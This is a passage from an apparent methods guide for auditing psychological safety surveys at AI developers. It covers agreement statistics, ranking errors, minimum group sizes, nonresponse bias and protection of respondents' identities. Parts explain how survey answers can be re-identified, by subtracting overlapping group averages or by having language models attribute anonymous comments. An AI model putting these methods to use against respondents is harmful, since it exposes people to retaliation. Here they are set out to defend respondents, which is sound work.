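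People on a team tend to agree with one another more when an item is worded to describe their team rather than themselves. "People on my team can say that a safety test was inadequate" is about the same team for everyone who answers. The statement in the example is about each person's own prospects, so a star researcher and a new contractor could truthfully give opposite answers.

### How closely do members agree?

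The most common measure of agreement is r_wg, which James, Demaree and Wolf (1984), in *Estimating within-group interrater reliability with and without response bias*, introduced. It compares the variance of a team's answers with the variance expected if everyone had answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − *s*² / *σ*²

Here *s*² is the observed variance and *σ*² is the variance expected from random answers. For an item with *A* equally likely answers, *σ*² is (*A*² − 1) / 12, which is 2 for a five-point item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the answers are as spread out as random ones.

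Team A's answers have a variance of 0.21, so its r_wg is 1 − 0.21/2, or about .89. Team B's answers have a variance of 3.36, so its r_wg is −.68. A negative value means the answers are more spread out than random answers would be, usually because people cluster at opposite ends of the scale.

Researchers conventionally report negative agreement values as zero. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, notes that this loses information. A team that ticked boxes at random and a team split between confident and frightened people could both score zero. *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001) found in simulations that the practice also makes agreement look higher than it is, although the error is negligible when agreement is strong.

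A team's answers are traditionally averaged only if agreement among its members is at least .70. According to O'Neill, this cutoff was based on little more than a phone call in 1987. A more detailed scale treats values up to .30 as no agreement, .31 to .50 as weak, .51 to .70 as moderate, .71 to .90 as strong and above .90 as very strong.

The random baseline is also questionable. Careless or cautious employees probably don't choose all five answers equally often, and many will favour the positive ones. Suppose 5, 15, 20, 35 and 25 per cent of them would choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The expected variance is then 1.34 instead of 2. A team with an observed variance of 0.6 would have an r_wg of .70 with the usual baseline but only .55 with this one. Researchers who want to justify averaging a team's answers therefore have an incentive to use the usual baseline.

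For a scale with *J* items, researchers often use a version called r_wg(J). If *r* is the r_wg calculated from the items' average variance, then

r_wg(J) = *Jr* / (*Jr* + 1 − *r*)

This version, r_wg(J), can make serious disagreement look acceptable. If answers are three-quarters as spread out as random ones, *r* is .25, which would count as no agreement on a single item, but r_wg(J) on a seven-item scale such as Edmondson's is .70. In a real example from Bliese's *Multilevel Models in R*, 5,400 people in 99 groups rated their leadership on 11 items. Average agreement was .89 by this formula and .43 by an alternative that doesn't rise with the number of items. Auditors should ask which formula produced any agreement figure they receive.

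Very small teams are another problem. Bliese describes advice not to calculate r_wg for a group with fewer respondents than the item has answer options, so a five-point item would need at least five respondents.

### Do teams differ from one another?

Members of a team can agree simply because everyone in the company gives similar answers. Two other statistics, both called intraclass correlations, take account of differences between teams. If *B* is the variance between teams, *W* is the variance within them and *n* is the number of respondents per team, then

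ICC(1) = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

ICC(2) = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*)

ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from team membership. ICC(2) is the reliability of the team averages, meaning how well they distinguish one team from another. If the between-team variance *B* is 0.25 and the within-team variance *W* is 1, ICC(1) is .20. ICC(2) is then .67 with eight respondents per team and .50 with four.

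Researchers usually call an ICC(1) of .01 small, .10 moderate and .25 large, and want ICC(2) to be at least .60 or .70. Nijstad and colleagues examined 104 papers on teams from leading journals and found averages of .25 for ICC(1) and .58 for ICC(2), so published research often falls short of the ICC(2) threshold. They don't think a low ICC(2) is necessarily a serious problem, because it often results from small teams.

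*A question of time* reports ICC(1) values for psychological safety of between .14 and .26 at different points in time. At least 74 per cent of the variation therefore came from differences between members of the same team or from measurement error, which is a lot for a belief that members are supposed to share.

*Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs* (Woehr, Loignon and colleagues, 2015) showed why r_wg is not enough to justify a team score. The paper compared real teams with randomly generated "pseudo teams", whose members were not rating the same team. The results supported the existing cut-offs for the intraclass correlations, but pseudo teams could also reach an r_wg usually considered acceptable. For example, if most of a developer's staff tick 4, almost any eight of them will appear to agree, even if they work on different teams.

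*The ripple effect of strain in times of change* may be an example. Its psychological safety scores had an r_wg(J) of .81, which indicates strong agreement within teams, but an ICC(2) of .036. Unless that is a misprint for .36, only about 4 per cent of the variation in team averages reflected real differences between teams. The study used the averages anyway, noting that many scholars consider the .60 cut-off for ICC(2) arbitrary. An auditor should not rank teams on averages this unreliable.

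### Does agreement change what the average predicts?

Researchers use the term "climate strength" for how much a team's members agree about its climate. It could affect how useful an average is, because a team whose members all feel fairly safe may behave differently from one with five confident members and two frightened ones.

In *Safe Today, Tomorrow, and Together*, Fyhn (2022) found that psychological safety was more closely related to team performance when members agreed about it. But in exploratory analyses of teams with low psychological safety, having one member who felt safe among others who didn't was associated with better performance. Perhaps that person raises problems on behalf of the others, but the finding needs confirmation.

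Members often disagree about psychological safety even in senior leadership teams. The Center for Creative Leadership (2022), which trains managers, found significant variation within 62 per cent of such teams. It identified six typical patterns, and members shared a view in only one. The study covered 278 teams, and those with more agreement had some of the highest performance and least conflict.

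This doesn't show that agreement itself improves performance, because agreement and the average are mathematically linked. In a team of eight with an average of 4.75 on a five-point item, r_wg can't be lower than .75. Teams in strong agreement may therefore perform well because many of them have high averages. Findings about teams also may or may not apply to whole organisations. Dawson, González-Romá and colleagues, who studied 56 UK hospitals, noted that most research on climate strength concerned small teams or units, and they left open how far strong agreement is a good thing.

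Like Edmondson's study, this research mostly measured performance, not whether anyone kept quiet about a danger.

### Who disagrees with the rest of the team?

There is less evidence on which members are likely to feel less safe than their teammates. Nijstad and colleagues suggest that newcomers might, for example, or the only woman on a team of men. They also say that one member's very low score may mean the rest of the team is excluding that person. These are reasons to check whether scores differ by rank, length of service, sex or ethnicity, but they don't establish that scores do.

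Comparing company-wide averages is a poor way to find differences between junior and senior staff on the same team. Reich and colleagues surveyed a consulting firm where scores hardly varied by rank. Junior staff there could still have felt less safe than their senior teammates if a larger share of junior staff worked in safer teams.

A better method is to subtract each team's average from its members' answers and then analyse the differences across the company. If 60 new employees in 40 teams score, on average, 0.7 points below their team's mean, newcomers probably feel less safe than their teammates, and the auditor can report this without singling out any team. But the analysis needs each person's length of service, which makes answers easier to trace to individuals, so the auditor should collect only the characteristics that matter most.

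### When disagreement is the finding

Some researchers remove teams whose members disagree too much. Nijstad and colleagues mention a study that dropped teams with an agreement score (r_wg) below .50, but they generally advise against the practice because the disagreement may be informative. *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* found that 38.8 per cent of teams fell below .70 on its measure of safety climate, so it kept them in the main analysis. The main pattern also held when the analysis was limited to the 191 teams that reached .70 on all three staff-rated measures.

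Removing teams whose members disagree can be defensible in a study of typical teams, but it would be a serious mistake in an audit. With a cut-off of .70, an auditor would keep Team A and discard Team B, which has two frightened people. Low agreement is also too common to treat as an exception. Schmidt, Dunlop and O'Neill (2024), in *Identifying the structure of within‐team variance in ratings of team constructs*, note that reviews have routinely found substantial disagreement even when items ask about the team.

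The auditor should look at how Team B's answers are distributed and try to find out why. The two people might report to a different manager, work on a more sensitive project or have seen what happened to a colleague who complained. They might also have misread the scale, so the auditor should check their answers to similar items.

### Averages, unfavourable answers and the lowest teams

The choice of summary determines whether anyone notices Team B.

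| Summary | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| r_wg | .89 | −.68 (usually reported as 0) |
| Favourable answers (4 or 5) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Unfavourable answers (1 or 2) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The share of favourable answers, which the NHS publishes, shows a small difference between the teams. But a team with five favourable answers and three neutral ones would get the same score as Team B. The number of unfavourable answers is the clearest signal for an auditor, although it treats mild and strong disagreement the same and can shift a lot when one person changes their answer.

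The company-wide share of unfavourable answers should be broken down by team. Suppose 100 of 1,000 staff, in 125 teams of eight, say they couldn't safely tell their manager about a danger. The company-wide figure is 10 per cent whether those 100 people are spread across 100 teams, with one in each, or concentrated in 13. Spreading suggests a cause that affects the whole company, such as its severance terms, while concentration suggests a problem with particular managers. The auditor should therefore also report how many teams have at least two unfavourable answers, and compare that number with the 23 or so expected if the 100 people were scattered at random.

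Listing the lowest-scoring teams helps the auditor decide where to hold interviews, but chance has the most influence at the bottom of the ranking.

### Why rankings of small teams produce false alarms

Suppose a company has 100 teams of eight, and staff feel equally safe in all of them. If individual answers average 3.75 with a standard deviation of 1, a team's average has a standard error of about 0.35. By chance alone, the lowest team would typically score about 2.9 and the highest about 4.6. Someone reading the ranking might wrongly conclude that the lowest team's manager was frightening people and the highest team's manager was exceptional.

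Statistical tests don't remove the problem. If the auditor flags any team whose average is low enough to occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time, they will flag about five of these 100 identical teams. Repeating the test for six items would produce about 30 false flags. The lowest team's score would also probably rise the following year even if nobody did anything, and its manager might get the credit.

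Small teams are especially likely to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking because their average scores vary more by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is 0.5 for a team of four and 0.25 for a team of 16.

Shrinkage estimates reduce these errors by moving each team's average towards the company average, with larger adjustments for less reliable averages:

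estimate = company average + ICC(2) × (team average − company average)

The analyst calculates ICC(2) separately for each team, using its number of respondents. Suppose the company average is 3.75 and ICC(1) is .20. A team of four with an average of 2.75 has an ICC(2) of .50, so its estimate is 3.25. A team of 16 with an average of 2.95 has an ICC(2) of .80, so its estimate is 3.11. The larger team is now the greater concern, despite its higher average, because that average is based on more answers. If all the teams were really the same, ICC(2) would be close to zero and every estimate would be close to 3.75.

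Shrinkage also causes the auditor to miss some unsafe teams. Suppose several developers pool results from 1,000 teams of eight, again with an ICC(1) of .20 and an overall average of 3.75. If true team averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 67 teams have a true average below 3. The table shows what happens if the auditor flags every team that scores below 3.

| | Raw averages | Shrinkage estimates |
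|---|---|---|
| Teams flagged | 110 | 33 |
| Flagged correctly | 47 | 23 |
| Flagged wrongly | 63 | 10 |
| Unsafe teams missed | 20 | 44 |

Which error matters more depends on how the flag is used. If it leads only to a few interviews, 63 false alarms may be acceptable in order to find 24 more unsafe teams. If it affects a manager's bonus or appears in a report to the board, the auditor should use the shrinkage estimates and give a margin of error for each.

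A developer with only ten teams can't estimate the variance between them well enough to rely on shrinkage. The auditor could instead show raw averages with wide margins of error, if the groups are large enough to protect people's identities. Shrinkage also doesn't reveal disagreement within a team. Teams A and B would both have an estimate of 3.75, so the auditor would still need to look at the unfavourable answers.

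## How small a group can be reported without identifying people?

Large staff surveys usually set a minimum reporting group size, showing a group's results only if at least five or ten of its members answered. No single number makes a group safe to report, because people can often combine two results, each above the minimum, and work out what one person said. A high minimum also hides problems. Under a minimum of ten, the two teams of eight in the previous section would not appear in a report, and nobody would learn about the two frightened people in Team B.

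### Current minimums

Public bodies tend to set higher minimums than commercial survey platforms:

- **NHS Staff Survey:** NHS Staff Survey's *Guidance for Contractors 2026* tells the firms that run the survey to hide results for any group with fewer than ten responses. One reason is to protect individuals, and the other is that results from so few people are unreliable.
- **US federal employees:** The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to run the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey centrally and gave agencies results for work units of ten, according to NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019). In June 2026 it announced that agencies would run their own surveys, as Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* describes. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook*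 (2026) keeps ten as the minimum and recommends more when a combination of personal details could identify someone.
- **Commercial platforms:** The default is five in Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* and Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)*, and four in Gallup's *Are there times when I won't receive a report*.

In *What is a key rationale for setting 5 as the lower bound* (2023), Microsoft employee benho gives part of the reasoning for a minimum group size of five. If two people average 3 and you learn that one of them answered 5, you know the other answered 1. With three people, knowing one answer still leaves two unknown. That argument only requires a minimum of three, so five includes a margin of safety.

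The NHS minimum of ten applies to the number of responses, so if half the staff respond, as in the NHS, a team needs about 20 members to meet it.

### How subtraction reveals one person's answer

Suppose the 12 members of a team rate from 1 to 5 whether they could safely tell their manager that their work is unsafe, and their average is 3.50. The survey dashboard also lets the manager filter by length of service, and the 11 people who have been there for more than a year average 3.73. Both groups are above the minimum of ten, so the dashboard shows both averages.

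The 12 answers add up to 12 × 3.50 = 42. The 11 answers add up to 11 × 3.73 = 41.03, so the exact total must be 41, because every answer is a whole number. The newcomer therefore answered 42 − 41 = 1. The manager can work this out even though the dashboard would not show a result for newcomers.

Rounding to one decimal place would still reveal the newcomer's answer, because averages of 3.5 and 3.7 are possible only with totals of 42 and 41. Rounding to the nearest half point would hide it, since both averages would become 3.5 and the newcomer could have given any answer.

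Survey companies know about this problem. Culture Amp's *Confidentiality protections in reporting* gives a similar example, in which eight people average 85 per cent and seven of them average 90 per cent, so the eighth must have scored 50. Workday describes a country manager with 49 people in their reporting line. If the software also shows results for all 50 people in the country, someone could compare the two results and work out the manager's own answers. A minimum group size of 40 would not prevent this, because both groups are larger than 40 and differ by only one person. Workday and Qualtrics therefore let customers also set a minimum for the number of people by which two groups differ.

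Rounding protects large groups better than small ones. With 1,000 respondents and an average given to two decimal places, the calculated total could be off by as much as 5, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest possible answers. But if the dashboard shows exact counts, such as 137 unfavourable answers out of 1,000, subtraction can still reveal whether one person answered unfavourably.

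### Other ways that scores identify people

If all ten members of a team say they fear punishment, the team's result reveals everyone's answer. Unanimous results like this are most likely in badly run teams, where revealing answers does the most harm. If each member of a badly run team has an 80 per cent chance of being afraid, independently of the others, everyone will be afraid in about a third of teams of five and about a tenth of teams of ten. Reporting extreme results as "more than 80 per cent" stops a manager from being certain how each person answered, but the manager will still have a good idea.

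Answers to several demographic questions can together identify a person. Five job functions, four lengths of service, three offices and two sexes make 120 combinations. With 600 respondents, that is an average of five people in each, and some combinations will contain only one. Dashboards that let managers apply several filters at once also create more pairs of groups whose results can be subtracted to work out those of a smaller group. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) describes dashboards with 20 background characteristics, but users can apply only one at a time to a single organisation's results, and two to the national results.

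When a survey is repeated, a manager can try to work out one person's answer from the change in the average. If the newcomer leaves and the team's average rises from 3.50 to 3.73 in the next survey, the manager may conclude that the newcomer answered 1. This is only a guess, because the others could have changed their answers, but the manager might act on it anyway. A dashboard that updates while the survey is open is worse, because a manager who knows who has just finished can compare the averages before and after. An auditor should release no results until the survey closes.

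### Can a language model tell who wrote a comment?

Written comments can identify people through their content. In a small team, everyone may know who ran the test that a comment describes. Language models have also made it much easier to identify people from their writing style and subject matter.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested whether AI could identify the writers of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer from a single review 55 per cent of the time, with no web access or samples of anyone's writing. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, giving the model a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised the figure from 55 to 76 per cent.

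These reviewers are the sort of people AI developers employ, but survey comments are usually much shorter than reviews. On another set of private reviews, the model named the writer of 68 per cent of ordinary reviews and 31 per cent of senior reviewers' shorter summaries. Identification also depended on the model having learned about the person in training. It did not identify any conference reviewer it rated as completely unfamiliar, so an engineer who has published nothing would have been much harder to identify in this test.

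Inside a company, that engineer has less protection. A manager only has to choose among the members of one team, and may have years of their emails to compare with the comment. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and a similarly short list of five experts who might have written it. The model was an older one, Qwen2.5-72B, but it still picked the right expert 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The papers' most junior authors were almost as easy to identify as the most senior.

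Twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task were right only 11 per cent of the time. A manager's guess about who wrote a comment may therefore be wrong, and could lead to retaliation against someone who didn't write it. Models also make mistakes. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence on public texts, it was right 87 per cent of the time, so about one name in eight was wrong.

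The NHS requires its contractors to remove names, dates of birth, contact details and similar information from comments before passing them on. Contractors may split comments by department only if the department has at least nine comments, and it must not be possible to trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff. A comment that meets these rules could still identify its writer through a distinctive phrase or a description of a test that only one person ran.

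### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against subtraction is to hide more results. Suppose a department has three teams, with 14, 12 and 7 respondents. If the auditor hides only the team of seven, anyone can work out its result by subtracting the other two teams from the department's total. If the auditor also hides the team of 12, subtraction gives only the combined result for 19 people. Statisticians call this secondary suppression, and its drawback is that it hides a team that was large enough to report. The alternative is to change the total. England's Department for Education requires researchers who use its data to adjust a total when they hide one of its components.

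Government statisticians also round counts to the nearest 5 or 10. *Data management in official statistics policy* notes that the rounded figures may not add up to the total.

Merging small teams allows their answers to be included in the results, but it can mask a problem in one team. If four of six evaluators are afraid to raise concerns, and so is one of 14 product engineers, the merged result is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. Separately, the figures would be 67 and 7 per cent. The company should settle the groups in advance. Organisations in the NHS survey can't change their groups once the survey has closed and the contractor has submitted the data, which stops anyone from merging a team because its score was embarrassing. It also stops people from requesting new groupings until they find two that differ by only a few people, whose answers they could work out by subtracting one result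 from the other.

Asking fewer and broader demographic questions reduces the number of rare combinations. With five job functions, two lengths of service and no questions about office or sex, the 120 combinations above become ten, with an average of 60 people in each. But the auditor could no longer tell whether women, or people in a particular office, felt less safe.

The auditor can paraphrase comments instead of quoting them. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite private reviews to disguise their authors' style, the accuracy of two other authorship tests, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fell from about 41 per cent to about 15. They did not try the strongest model, Fable 5.2, on the rewritten texts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also made news articles harder to attribute by using a model's reasons for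 suspecting an author to guide the rewriting.

Paraphrasing loses the exact words that made the Texas City survey striking, and it may introduce subtle errors. It also leaves in facts that only one person knew, so the auditor should remove those by hand. An auditor of an AI developer should not paraphrase with the company's own model unless the company cannot access the logs.

### Differential privacy

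Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. The analyst adds random noise, and the amount depends on a number called epsilon (*ε*). Take two sets of answers, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in what one person said. For every possible set of published results, the definition requires

P(result from *D*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result from *D*′)

A smaller epsilon gives more protection. With *ε* = 1, the right-hand side is about 2.72 times the probability from *D*′. If a manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an engineer is afraid, the published result can raise that to at most 73 per cent, even if the manager knows how everyone else answered. The manager can't get around this limit by subtraction, provided that epsilon covers everything the analyst publishes.

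One person's answer can change a count by at most 1. To publish one count with differential privacy, the analyst can therefore add noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is *e*^(−*εt*). This equals 5 per cent when

*t* = ln(20) / *ε*

With *ε* = 1, the noise moves the count by no more than about 3 in 95 per cent of cases. This barely matters for a company where 60 of 300 respondents are afraid, because the published figure will usually be between 19 and 21 per cent. But if two of eight people on a team are afraid, the published count will usually be anywhere from −1 to 5. An auditor who saw a 2 could not rule out that nobody was afraid, or that more than half the team was.

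Each count needs more noise as the number of questions grows. To keep a total epsilon of 1 across six questions, the analyst must use about 0.17 for each, and the noise could then move each count by up to 18. Later surveys of the same people also add to the total epsilon. Differential privacy is therefore useful for company-wide figures, but it can't make a small team reportable. Unlike garbling, this design also leaves the administrator holding everyone's true answers.

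### What to do about small safety teams

At an AI developer, the people most likely to notice a dangerous model may work in teams too small to have their survey results reported separately. Suppose a company has six people evaluating models, five trying to provoke harmful behaviour from them, and seven protecting them from theft. If results are reported only for groups of at least ten respondents, none of these teams would have its own results, even if all 18 people answered.

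Several surveys can be combined to reach the minimum group size, but the minimum should count individuals rather than responses, because two years of answers from six people could still identify them. Workday counts individuals when it combines up to a year of responses before showing comments. This requires a record of who answered, so the survey can't be anonymous. Combining years also hides change. If a team's average falls from 4.5 to 2.5 after a new director arrives, the two-year average will be 3.5.

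Pooling by function is usually better. The auditor could report one result for all 18 people whose job is to find or prevent dangers, which is closer to the audit's question than a result for "research". If four of the six evaluators are afraid to raise concerns and nobody else is, the pooled figure is 22 per cent. The board would learn that there is a problem, but not which team has it.

An auditor could also interview all 18 people in about a week, which would avoid singling out those who complained. But the interviewer would know who said what, and the notes may not stay private. In 2018 the US Census Bureau reconsidered how it protects people in qualitative research, partly because of a legal request that involved releasing focus-group transcripts. Auditors should keep brief notes without names and should not promise that no court could obtain them. AIWI, a nonprofit surveying AI company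 staff, offers encrypted interviews and stores contact details separately from survey answers.

The remaining option is to let an outside auditor see the results for each small team while the company sees only the pooled figure, under access rules agreed in advance. The auditor would learn that four of the six evaluators are afraid and could concentrate on that team's records. Staff have to trust the auditor, and the auditor's report can still identify people. If the company has only one evaluation team, reporting that "an evaluation team is frightened" identifies it, and its manager may then retaliate against all six members.

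The best approach for most developers is probably to give the company pooled results, give team results only to the auditor, and interview everyone in the function. Pooling over time is a weaker choice because an auditor usually needs to know how things stand now.

### Do staff believe the promises?

These protections improve answers only if staff believe in them. Confidentiality guidance from the NHS Staff Survey (2026) describes confidentiality as "a key concern for some staff" and suggests telling them that their answers are "completely confidential and anonymous". But it also explains that the contractor holds their details together with their answers, so the survey is confidential but not anonymous. Staff who notice the contradiction may doubt the rest of what they are told.

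OPM considers ambiguity about anonymity and access one of the most common causes of low participation. Its new system could add to staff concerns about anonymity because it requires agencies to send OPM and the White House budget office a record for each respondent, including a work unit code and an answer about whether they could disclose a violation without fear of reprisal. OPM tells agencies to explain this to staff.

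Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* includes a notice for companies that can export individual answers. The notice first says that responses are confidential and reported in groups of five or more, and only later that a limited number of people at the company will have access to identifiable responses. Employees who miss the later statement will trust the survey too much, and those who read it may give safer answers.

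Quantum Workplace's *Minimum response threshold* warns that a low minimum may cause people to avoid the survey or answer dishonestly. This is a vendor's advice rather than an experimental finding. In the garment-factory experiment, leaving out the team questions made no clear difference, but those workers may have felt identifiable anyway because interviewers had telephoned them.

Employees who doubt that the survey protects their identity may skip it, leave demographic questions blank or say they feel safe when they don't. False reports of feeling safe are the hardest for an auditor to notice because they make the company look better. If a company's score gets worse after it improves its identity protections, employees may be answering more honestly.

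An auditor could test whether the minimum group size affects how people answer by telling a random half of staff that no group smaller than ten will appear in the report, and the other half that no group smaller than 30 will. Both promises would be true if the auditor reported only groups of at least 30. More reports of fear among staff given the higher minimum would suggest that it does affect answers. The survey could also end by asking, "Do you think anyone at the company could find out how you answered?" Some who think so will be afraid to say yes, so the true share is probably higher than the survey shows.

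## What does a low response rate do to the findings?

A low response rate leaves more room for error, but an auditor can't tell from the rate alone how large the error is or which way it goes. The result will be about right even when most employees skip the survey, as long as they feel much the same as those who answer. But if frightened employees skip it because they doubt the promises made to respondents, the company will look safer than it is.

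### The formula for nonresponse bias

If a share *r* of staff respond and have an average of *R*, and the others would have had an average of *N*, then

average for all staff = *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the nonresponse bias:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

Suppose 60 per cent of staff respond, and 80 per cent of them feel able to raise concerns. If only 50 per cent of non-respondents feel able, the survey overstates the true figure of 68 per cent by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. At a second company, only 30 per cent respond, but the share who feel able is just 5 points lower among non-respondents. That survey overstates the true figure by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, so it is more accurate despite having half the response rate.

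An auditor knows the response rate and how respondents answered, but not how nonrespondents would have answered, so the auditor can't work out the bias from the response rate alone. Nonrespondents' views also differ from question to question, so a survey could be accurate about pay and badly wrong about retaliation.

The response rate can be a weak guide to how biased a survey's findings are. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes two American opinion surveys with response rates of 25 and 50 per cent, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate, 61 per cent, but its estimate of poor health was 19 per cent lower than that of a census that nearly everyone answered. A compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. However, *Against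 All Odds* cites a newer meta-analysis of 69 papers, by Cornesse and Bosnjak, in which lower response rates were associated with more bias.

A high response rate is mildly reassuring at best. According to NHS Staff Survey guidance (2025), there is no definitive threshold for a "good" response rate, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more representative data or a more engaged workforce.

### How wrong could the result be?

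The auditor can still work out the lowest and highest possible values of the true figure. In the first example, the respondents who feel able to raise concerns make up 0.6 × 80 = 48 per cent of all staff. The true figure is 48 per cent if none of the nonrespondents feel able to, and 48 + 40 = 88 per cent if all of them do. The range is always as wide as the share of staff who did not respond, regardless of the company's size.

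An assumption about the nonrespondents narrows the range, and the auditor should state it so that readers can disagree.

| Assumed share of nonrespondents who feel able | Possible share of all staff |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent | 48 to 88 per cent |
| Between half the respondents' figure and the same figure (40 to 80 per cent) | 64 to 80 per cent |
| Slightly lower than the respondents' figure, or the same (70 to 80 per cent) | 76 to 80 per cent |

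The auditor can also run the calculation backwards. To meet the Future of Life Institute's benchmark of 70 per cent among all staff, at least 55 per cent of the nonrespondents would have to feel able to raise concerns (48 + 0.4 × 55 = 70). The auditor then only has to judge whether 55 per cent is believable.

The ranges are wide even for very large surveys. In the 2025 NHS survey, 49 per cent of staff responded, and 71.1 per cent of them felt secure raising a clinical concern. Ignoring the survey's weighting, the true figure for all staff could be anywhere from about 35 to 86 per cent. The usual margin of error for 750,000 responses is about a tenth of a percentage point, but it covers only chance variation in random sampling, not differences between staff who respond and those who don't.

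Counts of respondents can also understate the number of employees affected. Patient Safety Learning calculated from the 2023 survey that more than 200,000 NHS employees could not say they would feel secure raising concerns. That count covers only the roughly 707,000 people who responded. Among all 1.4 million employees, the number could be as high as about 900,000, if none of the non-respondents could say so either.

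### Response rates in two large staff surveys

The NHS Staff Survey's response rate fell sharply in the early 2010s and has since mostly recovered. The figures up to 2017 come from *Openness in the NHS*, and the last two from the NHS Staff Survey (2026).

| Year | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 157,667 | 54% |
| 2012 | 101,169 | 50% |
| 2013 | 203,028 | 49% |
| 2014 | 255,150 | 42% |
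| 2015 | 298,817 | 41% |
| 2017 | 478,872 | 45% |
| 2024 | 774,820 | 51% |
| 2025 | 766,285 | 49% |

The NHS Staff Survey's response rate fell most in 2014, by 7 percentage points, as many organisations switched from surveying a sample of staff to inviting everyone. More than 200,000 extra people received the survey that year, according to NHS England's *The 2014 NHS Staff Survey in England* (2015), and the number of responses rose by a quarter. More responses let the NHS report on smaller teams, but they don't reduce nonresponse bias.

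NHS England, the national body that oversees the trusts, also surveys its own staff. NHS England (2026) reports that 66 per cent of them responded in 2025, its highest rate to date. But their engagement score fell from 6.47 to 5.91 out of 10 and morale from 5.73 to 5.35, according to Workplace Journal's *NHS England reports drop in staff engagement and morale in 2025 survey* (2026). Unhappy staff may have been keener to answer, so a company could be wrong to present a record response rate as a sign of trust.

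About half of the employees invited to take the US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey responded in 2015, about a third in 2021 and about 41 per cent in 2024. OPM cancelled the 2025 survey despite a law requiring one every year, and its director, Scott Kupor, said the agency needed more time to remove diversity-related questions (Government Executive, *OPM will forego FEVS in 2025, despite law requiring it*, 2025).

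The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran a replacement survey, which unions and employee groups promoted. It received 11,000 responses, and the Department of Labor's score fell to 36.4 from 71 the year before, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. Kupor dismissed the survey, saying it had a 0.5 per cent response rate. Strictly speaking, it had no response rate because it was opt-in, like the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of AI staff. But he was right to be cautious, because the fall could reflect a collapse in morale, unhappy employees being more willing to answer, or both.

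The surveys that agencies now run themselves must cover at least 10 proposed questions. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) requires agencies to report the results within 90 days but otherwise lets them choose their own timing and methods. Response rates from these surveys will therefore be difficult to compare with the 2024 figure. A company can cancel or redesign a survey just when the results would be most useful, so an auditor who finds a missing year should ask who decided to skip it and why.

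### People who forget and people who refuse

Researchers distinguish passive nonrespondents, who meant to answer but didn't get round to it, from active nonrespondents, who deliberately refused.

Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues (2003), in *Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey*, studied 405 people. They used a method called population profiling, which gets round the problem that nonrespondents leave no answers to analyse:

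1. Researchers find a setting, such as a class, where almost everyone completes a first questionnaire. It covers attitudes and personality.
2. Several weeks later, the same people receive an invitation to a survey that seems unrelated.
3. The researchers use the first questionnaire to compare those who answer the second with those who don't.

Active nonrespondents, who made up only about 15 per cent, were less satisfied than respondents with the organisation behind the survey. Most nonrespondents were passive, and their attitudes were similar to respondents'. Rogelberg and colleagues concluded that nonresponse bias was not a substantial concern for questions about satisfaction.

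However, the participants were students rating their university. In *Organizational survey response*, a review, Spitzmüller and Glenn (2006) point out that studies of employees had relied on whether people intended to answer a future survey. One such study, *Employee attitude surveys* (Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues, 2000), covered 194 employees from many organisations. Those who intended to refuse were less satisfied with their supervisors and jobs and more inclined to quit, but their satisfaction with pay and promotion was not significantly different.

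Satisfaction with supervisors is closer to an auditor's subject than satisfaction with pay, so refusers could matter more in a speak-up survey. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 staff respond, 300 forget to and 100 refuse, and that 80 per cent of those who respond or forget feel able to raise concerns, but only 20 per cent of refusers do. The survey would report 80 per cent, only 6 points above the true figure of 74 per cent for all staff. But refusers, a tenth of the staff, would make up 80 of the 260 people who don't feel able to raise concerns, almost a third of the group the auditor most needs to hear from.

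Staff who miss a survey without deciding to refuse it can also bias the findings. In *Nonresponse bias and Survey Outcome Representativeness*, a study of military personnel, Kang (2012) divides these passive nonrespondents into people the survey never reached, people on leave, people with too much work and people with technical problems. At an AI developer, the staff with too much work might be safety evaluators in the week before a release, who would have the most recent concerns to report.

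Employees who keep quiet at work may also be less likely to answer a survey about speaking up. If so, a low response rate will lead the survey to overstate how often staff raise concerns. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in surveys of volunteering. Volunteers are more likely to respond, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how many people volunteer.

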